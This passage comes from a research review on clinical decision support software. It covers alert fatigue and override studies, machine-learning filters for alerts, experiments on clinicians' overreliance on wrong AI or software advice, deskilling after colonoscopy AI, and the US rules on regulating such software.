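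Many overrides are correct. Karen Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 medication alerts that outpatient prescribers received while writing roughly two million orders. The prescribers overrode 82,889 (52.6%). The researchers checked 600 of these overrides against patients' charts and judged about half appropriate.

The average conceals an enormous difference between types of alert. The table applies the study's percentages to 100 alerts of each of two types.

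| Per 100 alerts | Overridden | Appropriately | Inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has a recorded allergy | 77 | 71 | 6 |
| Drug or dose may not suit the patient's kidneys | 78 | 9 | 69 |

Prescribers were right to dismiss the allergy alert, which was mostly wrong, but they also dismissed the kidney alert, which was mostly right. The override rates alone don't show this difference. The exact figures are uncertain because the reviewers had only 600 overrides across all alert types, but other studies found the same pattern. AHRQ PSNet summarises an analysis of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which clinicians overrode about four in five, and reviewers judged over 96% of those overrides appropriate. In a later study of hospital inpatients, also led by Nanji, only 2.2% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

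Even inappropriate overrides may have causes other than fatigue. Ray and colleagues reason that tired clinicians would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. Prescribers did dismiss allergy and kidney alerts at similar rates, but the overall rate was only 53%, so they must have dismissed some other types much less often. They may have underestimated certain dangers, in which case making warnings clearer would help more than reducing their number.

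A chart review at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul found even fewer alerts worth following. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 rule-based alerts about drugs ordered in the emergency department. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. The reviewers judged the doctors' responses appropriate in 353 cases (92.4%), but a doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have done equally well. Doctors wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts.

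The researchers chose 20 alerts because doctors often overrode them, so the 7.3% is not typical of the hospital's alerts. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were appropriate, and even less about the responses.

The same study casts doubt on override rates taken from computer logs. The log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because the doctor had changed or dropped the order. The chart review reclassified at least 155 of those as overrides, typically because the doctor had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

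### Volume, repetition and workload

Some of the best evidence on what makes clinicians less responsive to alerts comes from a network of community clinics in and around New York City. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders (for vaccinations and diabetes tests, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received between 2010 and mid-2013. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

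For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that relationship held at every level, the total number of reminders accepted per visit would be proportional to

n × 0.7ⁿ

where n is the number of reminders shown. This peaks at three reminders. At six, a clinician would accept about as many in total as at one, and would have dismissed several others along the way. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. But the formula takes a difference between clinicians and treats it as cause and effect. Clinicians who get more reminders also tend to have sicker patients, whose other problems may rightly come first, and the researchers could adjust for this only roughly.

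Repetition also mattered. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. Habit may explain this, but if the first override was right, the later ones probably were too.

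Clinicians might also respond less to an alert after seeing it for months, even when it concerns different patients. Ancker and colleagues studied six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

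The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance of alerts. This is weak evidence against workload as a cause, because a part-time doctor may have few visits a year and still be rushed in each one. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

Studies of total alert volume have had mixed results. An influential earlier review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. At a children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. This may mean that fewer alerts bring better responses, but the rate could also fall this much without any change in behavior. Suppose pharmacists received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. If the hospital removed 500 alerts that they would have overridden anyway, they would still accept 70, now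 out of 500, and the override rate would be 86%. The pharmacists would be spared 500 interruptions, but the lower rate would not show whether their fatigue had changed.

### False alarms, timing and wording

People tend to respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be right. If only 7% of alerts are appropriate and a clinician cannot tell which, this habit leads them to miss 93% of the appropriate ones. The doctors in Seoul did much better. They followed 13 of the 28 appropriate alerts and at most 14 of the 354 others, so they were using some judgement, but false alarms may still have led them to miss some of the other 15 appropriate alerts. More direct evidence comes from a small study of warfarin interaction alerts, cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time.

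Clinicians tolerate some false alarms more than others. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), one clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital considered false positives tolerable "for things that are more serious". Another often disagreed with the sepsis flag and could not remember ever catching a new case because of it.

Bad timing can make even a correct alert useless. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One described opening a chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the patient's resuscitation plan, which was not a priority then. Another compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Several recognised alerts by their colour or title and dismissed them without reading the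 rest, though some found even a glance a useful reminder. Interviews can identify causes but can't measure how much each one contributes. Vanderbilt's trial of a pop-up against a passive display showed that presentation can have a large effect.

A new type of algorithm can address some of these causes much better than others.

| Possible cause | What a different algorithm can change |
|---|---|
| False alarms | A great deal, if the new algorithm separates true cases from others more accurately |
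| Total volume | A great deal, but a hospital can also raise the threshold or switch alerts off |
| Repetition | Little; a waiting period between alerts works with any algorithm |
| Timing and wording | Little; these depend mostly on when the software runs and who designs the message |
| Workload | Almost nothing, apart from the time that fewer alerts would save |

Advanced AI does not by itself solve the problem of repeated alerts. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) tested ICUGuardian, an AI agent that follows intensive care patients over time, on stored records. It detected 71.4% of one kind of deterioration, about the same share as a simple threshold rule with a waiting period between alerts, and issued 2.6 alerts for each event it detected, fewer than any other method in the test. ICUGuardian includes a fixed procedure that merges repeated alerts about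 the same episode, and its performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed that procedure. No clinicians received the alerts, so the test cannot show whether they would have ignored fewer of them.

### Whether clinicians respond better to learned alerts

Published response rates for learned models vary about as widely as those for rules. MedAware's alerts often led to changes in orders, but clinicians in Kenya seldom followed AI Consult's red alerts in full. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that covers AI for sepsis, cites a study in which 30% of nurses, but only 9% of doctors and other prescribers, reported that an alert from an early-warning system had changed a patient's care. For rules, *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

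We cannot use these numbers to rank the two types of algorithm, because their alerts require different responses. A doctor can accept a drug alert by cancelling an order, but a sepsis alert requires an examination and perhaps blood tests, and the doctor may already be treating the patient. Alert fatigue also occurs outside prescribing software. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled the alarms.

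Repeat blood tests allow a fairer comparison because one hospital group has discouraged them with a learned model and another with a written rule. Doctors often order daily complete blood counts for patients whose results are stable, and the blood drawn can contribute to anaemia. Stanford's SmartAlert predicts whether the next count will be stable and, if so, prompts the doctor to reconsider the order.

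*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions to eight units at two hospitals. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts if the software showed the alert to their doctor and 1.82 if it did not, a reduction of 15%. The researchers found no adverse effect on the safety outcomes they tracked, though a pilot of this size could miss a rare harm.

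SmartAlert's predictions of stable counts were only slightly more reliable than assuming that every count would be stable. In early results from Stanford, 87% of the model's predictions that a count would be stable were correct, but the same results imply that about 83% of all the counts were stable. The model's main contribution was to hold back some of the alerts that might have led a doctor to skip an important test, since it identified 44% of the counts that turned out unstable.

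Four NYU hospitals used a rule for the same purpose. It triggers an alert if two blood counts within 72 hours show normal white cells and platelets, and haemoglobin of at least 8 grams per decilitre that has not changed by more than 1 gram. Saxena, Yang and colleagues report in *A Campus-Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS* that the alert fired 193,000 times in two and a half years, and that doctors decided not to order the test in nearly 37,000 cases (19%).

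The NYU figure may be too favourable, because some doctors probably ordered the test later, as the doctors in Seoul did with drugs. Stanford counted the tests patients had and compared them with those of a randomly chosen group, so the two percentages measure different things. Still, they give no reason to think that doctors are much more willing to follow a learned model than a sensible rule when both recommend the same action.

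### Learned filters that hide rule-based alerts

A hospital can also keep its rules and use a learned model to decide which alerts to show. When a rule fires, the model estimates the probability that the clinician will accept the alert. If the probability is below a threshold, the software hides the alert or displays it without interrupting the clinician.

Developers need a label for each past alert to train such a filter, and the easiest one to collect is what the clinician did. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) used 6,453 prescriptions from a Taiwanese hospital, each labelled by whether the doctor had accepted or rejected the alert. The inputs included the drug, the diagnosis, the department and the identity of the doctor. The best model, a neural network, predicted the doctors' responses with an AUROC of 0.94.

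That is a high score for predicting behaviour, but it does not measure whether the behaviour was right. In Nanji's outpatient study, prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, so a filter trained on their responses could treat the two alike. Hiding both would remove allergy warnings that were mostly useless and kidney warnings that were mostly valuable. If the filter also uses the doctor's identity, it may hide the most alerts from the doctors who dismiss them most carelessly.

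Hiding alerts can preserve a doctor's habit of dismissing them, even if the filter predicts perfectly. Such a filter would hide only alerts that the doctor was about to dismiss, so no patient's treatment would change that day. But a doctor who never sees an alert can't start taking it seriously. Hidden alerts also produce no new responses, so the filter would keep predicting from doctors' old habits after the doctors had changed or left. A hospital could reduce this problem by still showing a small random sample of the alerts it would otherwise hide. Poly and colleagues suggest sending each doctor a weekly email about the hidden alerts, which would keep doctors informed but might arrive too late for the patient.

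The threshold for hiding alerts determines how many useful ones a hospital loses in exchange for fewer interruptions. In 2022, Siru Liu and colleagues published a filter that hid 54.1% of the medication alerts in a test on one organisation's past data, including only 430 that clinicians had accepted, or 0.9% of all accepted alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* lists the filter's threshold as a 6% probability of acceptance. By the reasoning behind net benefit, this treats one accepted alert as worth about 16 unnecessary interruptions (0.94/0.06). That ratio may suit a vaccine reminder, but it undervalues a warning about a drug combination that could kill the patient, so a single threshold for every alert is hard to justify.

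The type of learned model also affected the result. The 54% came from boosted trees, while a logistic regression for the same task hid 25% of the alerts and another method 14%. Each model had its own threshold, so the algorithms alone do not explain the differences.

A filter that suppresses alerts about duplicate laboratory tests carries less risk, since a mistake usually means one extra test. Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, studied 60,399 alerts at eight hospitals in the Partners HealthCare system, each advising a clinician to cancel a repeated test. Their logistic regression predicted compliance with an AUROC of 0.82. Clinicians were less likely to comply if the patient's previous result had been abnormal, which is often a good reason to repeat a test. Baron and colleagues estimate that the filter could have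 avoided more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests.

That estimate comes from past data and assumes that clinicians would have treated the remaining alerts as before, whereas the hope is that they would pay more attention to them. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the few live tests, a six-week pilot of a filter on shingles vaccine reminders at New York University. The filter removed about two fifths of the reminders, while the weekly numbers of vaccine orders and of clinicians' interactions with the reminders stayed stable. It may have hidden reminders that clinicians would have ignored, so this does not show that they paid more attention to the rest.

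### Using a model to improve the rules

In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) at Vanderbilt later tried a safer use of the same kind of prediction. They trained models on almost three million alerts from 2019 and 2020, of which clinicians had accepted 12.3%. They then extracted if-then statements describing when clinicians were very unlikely to accept an alert, and turned these into suggested exceptions for experts to review. One suggestion concerned an alert against giving certain painkillers during pregnancy, which was firing for patients on the postpartum ward who had already given birth.

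The process produced 1,727 suggestions, of which the researchers classed 96 as helpful. Of these 96, 76 fully or partly matched changes that Vanderbilt's staff had already made by other means, which suggests that the method finds real problems. Clinicians endorsed the other 20. Together, the 96 changes would have prevented 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. Two alerts account for 92% of that reduction. One asked staff to confirm that a patient had arrived in bed, and the other concerned incomplete lists of the medicines patients took at home. The researchers did not test whether the changes would improve clinicians' responses or patients' health.

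An automatic filter might have made changes that the experts rejected. One suggestion would have switched off an urgent alert about suicidal patients for clinicians in a behavioural health department, because they seldom accepted it. The experts replied that a clinician's department did not affect whether the patient needed a safety assessment, and that the low acceptance rate might be a reason to retrain the staff. Another suggestion would have turned off a reminder for nurses at one hospital to record children's weights, which doctors need to calculate safe doses. The experts could reject both suggestions because they saw the model's findings as readable rules before anyone changed the alerts.

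## Why clinicians follow wrong advice

The Vanderbilt experts who rejected dangerous suggestions had time to think, and their task was to look for mistakes. A doctor who gets advice during a clinic has less time and is usually trying to do something else. A doctor who relies too heavily on the software can make an error of commission (acting on wrong output) or an error of omission (missing a problem the software did not flag).

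Clinicians have made errors of commission by following computer readings of electrocardiograms. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots. A doctor who relies on software to flag dangerous drug interactions makes an error of omission by prescribing such a combination when no warning appears. The Boston reminder about thyroid tests may have led to errors of this kind while it was failing, if doctors had come to depend on it.

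The electrocardiogram study dates from 2004, so overreliance predates today's AI. One of the most informative experiments on overreliance used ordinary prescribing alerts.

### Correct, missing and false prescribing alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the final two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of requested drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For three others, it flagged the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

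| Software | Scenarios in which the student missed the dangerous prescription | Scenarios in which the student withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missed danger and false alert | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions without any software, so the faulty software accounts for only 29 of the 78 percentage points in the bottom row. The faulty software does account for nearly all of the cases in which students withheld a safe drug.

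The experiment cannot show how much harm a missing alert does by itself, because every scenario with a missed danger also had a false alert. A student who had just removed a drug in response to the false alert may have assumed there was nothing more to look for.

The figures also give a rough idea of how good such software needs to be. Suppose it flags a share s of dangerous prescriptions, and students respond as they did here. The share they miss is then

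8.3% × s + 77.8% × (1 − s)

If s is more than about 41%, this is below the 49.1% they missed on their own. Imperfect software can therefore prevent many errors even if people rely on it too much. But Epic's first sepsis model flagged only a third of cases at Michigan. If doctors had relied on the absence of an alert as heavily as these students relied on the software, they could have missed more cases than without it, although doctors at the bedside have many other ways to notice sepsis.

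Experienced doctors might do better than students, and the experiment put no real patients at risk. The software was also wrong in half of the scenarios where it was switched on, a far higher error rate than most hospitals would tolerate.

### Wrong advice from learned models

In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from image models, some accurate and some deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw visual explanations of the models' predictions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased models made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations did not remove the effect. Newer trials use language models, which can produce several paragraphs of medical prose supporting a wrong diagnosis.

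*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

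Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the scores average all six cases, the difference in the three faulty ones was probably about twice as large. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

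However, no group worked without ChatGPT. Suppose a doctor would score 75% alone, 85% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice. The scores with correct and wrong advice differ by 20 points, but only 10 of those points are harm from the wrong advice, and the other 10 are the missed benefit of correct advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 doctors' answers before and after they saw a model's. Doctors who were initially wrong switched to the correct answer 64% of the time when the model was right, but those who were initially right abandoned the correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. The doctors' overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they had more opportunities to correct their own mistakes than to adopt the model's.

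Specialists who get poor advice in their own field can do much better. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care doctors to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients in six complex cases. The advice came from a learned model. In records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations had looked better on average than what the treating doctors did, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

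A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment. Doctors who saw a single recommendation made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so in only 31.8%. Without advice, doctors chose optimally 47.1% of the time, and chance could explain the difference from 56.3%.

These doctors sometimes relied too heavily on the model. They chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for doctors who had not seen its advice, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor. But many of those who got poor advice chose a treatment close to the recommended one, with a little more or less fluid or medication, and that was often a good choice. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Doctors can adjust a recommended dose but cannot partly follow a wrong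 diagnosis, which may be one reason the doctors in Qazi's study did worse.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) also found that nine primary care doctors rarely made their plans worse after reading AI recommendations. One doctor, for example, rejected a suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. With nine doctors, the study could easily have missed a tendency to follow rarer and more convincing mistakes.

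### The same advice with different labels

If doctors follow wrong advice because they have too much faith in computers, they should resist the same advice when they think it comes from a colleague. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh et al., 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half of the doctors that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

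Wrong advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from AI, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they relied on it no less in their diagnoses. Doctors' reported trust in a system is therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, similarly found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but accepted half of them.

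Of the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Gaube and colleagues call these doctors susceptible. Some of them may have found the X-rays difficult and would have been wrong anyway, but the experiment had no group working without advice to compare them with.

The label can matter in other circumstances. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials but gave doctors only correct advice, and the doctors were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from AI. This shows that they were willing to follow good advice, but not that the label would make them follow bad advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, by contrast, members of the public rated medical advice as somewhat less reliable when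 they believed AI had been involved.

The X-ray experiment is good evidence that clinicians can rely too much on advice even when no learned model produced it and they do not believe one did. The experiment varied only the supposed source of the advice, so it does not show whether learned models produce advice that is more persuasive or harder to check.

### What makes wrong advice convincing

Clinicians may follow wrong advice because a system's past accuracy has led them to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

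| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are large, but every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from this study how much those contributed. Showing some radiologists a few wrong suggestions early on would provide better evidence. Lyell and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which people noticed fewer failures when the automation was highly reliable.

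The table gives stronger support to inexperience as a cause. Accuracy fell by 60 points among the least experienced radiologists and by 37 among the most experienced. The X-ray study also found that radiologists resisted wrong advice more often than doctors with less training in reading X-rays. Experience protects doctors only partly, and it can also lead them to ignore correct advice. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors had stopped using the software, partly because of false alarms.

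Many clinicians suspect that fluent text makes language models unusually persuasive. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about wrong answers that sounded certain. Trainee general practitioners in Germany also described fluent answers as a source of bias, according to *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested the idea directly. A researcher could test it by giving some doctors a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and others the same diagnosis in a confident paragraph.

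Citations may have a similar effect. In the study of 46 doctors, those who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time if a citation supported it and 34% if not. Those who were right resisted the model's wrong answer 35% of the time if a citation supported it and 92% if not. These comparisons involve different questions, and a wrong answer with a supporting citation may also be more plausible for other reasons. Still, careful doctors ought to check citations, and here doing so may have made some mistakes harder to catch.

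There is less evidence about time pressure. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation in some scenarios and gave them longer drug lists in others, and neither change had a clear effect on overreliance. But the students could easily resume their work after the interruptions because their partly completed orders were still on the screen. The experiment also did not compare rushed students with unrushed ones, so it provides little evidence about doctors who are short of time.

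How hard the output is to check probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when they find it harder to verify an answer independently. The type of algorithm could affect overreliance in this way, because a doctor can look up a drug interaction in a minute but has no quick way to check a risk score that combines 100 variables.

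### Tests of possible remedies

The evidence that explanations stop clinicians from following wrong advice is weak. Explanations did not prevent the harm in Jabbour's experiment, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three kinds of supporting information among 121 participants. Average sensitivity was 62% in the group shown figures on the model's performance, 60% in the group shown which features had influenced its prediction, and 62% in the group shown similar examples. These results concern explanations added to a prediction, so they do not test Rudin's proposal to use a model that people can read in full.

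Confidence displays look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical confidence rating and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

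The ratings came from three other language models, so the display gave doctors new information about which recommendations were wrong. This second opinion may have helped the doctors do better without making them more vigilant. If all the models made the same mistake, a green light could make that mistake more convincing. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

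A hospital could instead ask doctors to decide before they see the output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first. Deciding first only partly solves the problem, since the 46 doctors in the other study had already committed to an answer and still gave up a correct one about a third of the time. Gaube and colleagues suggest showing advice only on request, but Qazi's first trial did that and wrong advice still did damage.

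Less forceful advice did not help the critical care doctors either. Sivaraman and colleagues showed some of them two or three options to consider and others a list of options to avoid, expecting this to leave more room for independent judgement. The first group chose optimally 47.9% of the time and the second 42.9%, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a single recommendation. Doctors also followed wrong advice about what to avoid. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, they chose one of the listed treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

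Another approach is to have the software withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to missing advice in a series of personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the remaining advice when the AI sometimes gave none, while people with less confidence in their expertise tended to accept less. The AI withheld advice at random and all the advice it gave was appropriate, so the experiment did not test whether withholding predictions protects people from bad advice.

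If a sepsis display is blank both when a patient's risk is low and when the model cannot make a reliable prediction, ward staff may wrongly assume that a patient the model could not assess is at low risk. Withholding unreliable predictions could therefore prevent some errors of commission but cause errors of omission. A message that the model could not assess the patient should reduce this risk, although staff who see it often may start to ignore it.

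### Whether doctors lose skill

Overreliance could also harm patients when the software is off, if doctors used to its help become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres then used the software for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

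Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 of the examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with software. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they search for polyps. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also criticises the lack of these data and suspects that the patients in the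 two periods differed in ways the adjustment did not remove.

In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with the software, still below the 28.4% they had found before anyone had it. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or something else lowered detection whether the software was on or off.

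Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because experienced doctors' skills would not change much in a few months. But the same reasoning makes it harder to believe that a few months of part-time software use eroded those skills. A loss of attention is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors may have become less focused and motivated. If so, the problem might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

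A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found that doctors' detection rates without the software held steady. It covered three years and 4,712 matched patients at one centre that had installed the software in half of its examination rooms.

A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different worry, that the software may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In the rooms without the software, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. A higher overall detection rate could hide such misses. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed despite the matching, but the possibility deserves a proper test.

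There is also good evidence that the software helps while it is on. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system and reports that detection rose among doctors of every skill level at hospitals with the device. A hospital would have to weigh that gain against any loss when the device is unavailable, but neither the Polish nor the Japanese study reliably estimates that loss.

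### How one clinician can ignore alerts and trust silence

Clinicians dismiss many alerts, yet they also miss dangers that the software does not flag. They can learn both habits from the same experience. The system described earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and is used on a ward where 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. Only 16 of its 163 alerts are correct (10%), but 833 of the 837 patients without an alert stay well (99.5%). A nurse who works with it for long enough will learn that most alerts are wrong and that patients without an alert almost always stay well.

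Most of this reassurance comes from how rarely patients deteriorate. If the software broke and never raised an alert, 98% of patients would still stay well, and the nurse might not notice the failure.

The 99.5% is also an average, and it does not apply to a patient who already looks ill. Suppose the nurse thinks a patient has a 30% chance of deteriorating and no alert appears. If the software is as accurate for such patients as for others, the chance falls to

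(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 9%

That risk is still high enough to justify calling a doctor. A nurse who treats the absence of an alert as proof that the patient is safe will miss about one deterioration for every eleven such patients.

A clinician who has to answer an interruptive alert may look for a reason to disagree, but nothing prompts a clinician to question the absence of an alert. Lyell's students sometimes missed dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared. They also failed to deal with the dangerous prescription in 8.3% of the scenarios with a correct alert, often explaining that the patient already took the drug or needed it for a particular condition.

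Efforts to reduce alert fatigue can make this worse. Suppose the hospital raises the alert threshold until sensitivity is 40% and specificity is 97%. Nurses now receive only 37 alerts, and 22% of them are correct, so they will probably take them more seriously. But the number of deteriorating patients without an alert rises from 4 to 12. Few nurses would notice, because the share of patients without an alert who stay well falls only from 99.5% to 98.8%. The hospital would log fewer alerts and perhaps fewer overrides, but it would find the eight additional missed patients only if it compared the alerts with the outcomes of every patient on the ward.

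## How regulators in the United States and Europe draw the line

Regulators usually have to decide from a description of the product whether anyone should check the software before it goes on sale. Hospitals can count the patients its alerts miss only after using it for a while. Some rules depend on the type of algorithm. The European Union's AI Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and a US rule on electronic health records requires extra information about models that learned from data. Medical device law in the United States and Europe depends mainly on what the software is for. A US non-discrimination rule covers how hospitals use a tool, even if the tool is a formula on paper.

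### The four criteria in US device law

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support from that category. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
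2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

None of the criteria mentions learning from data. Software that advises patients directly always fails the third criterion, however simple it is. The government can also withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, as a footnote in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains.

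That document was guidance, which explains how the FDA interprets the law but does not bind companies. The FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January.

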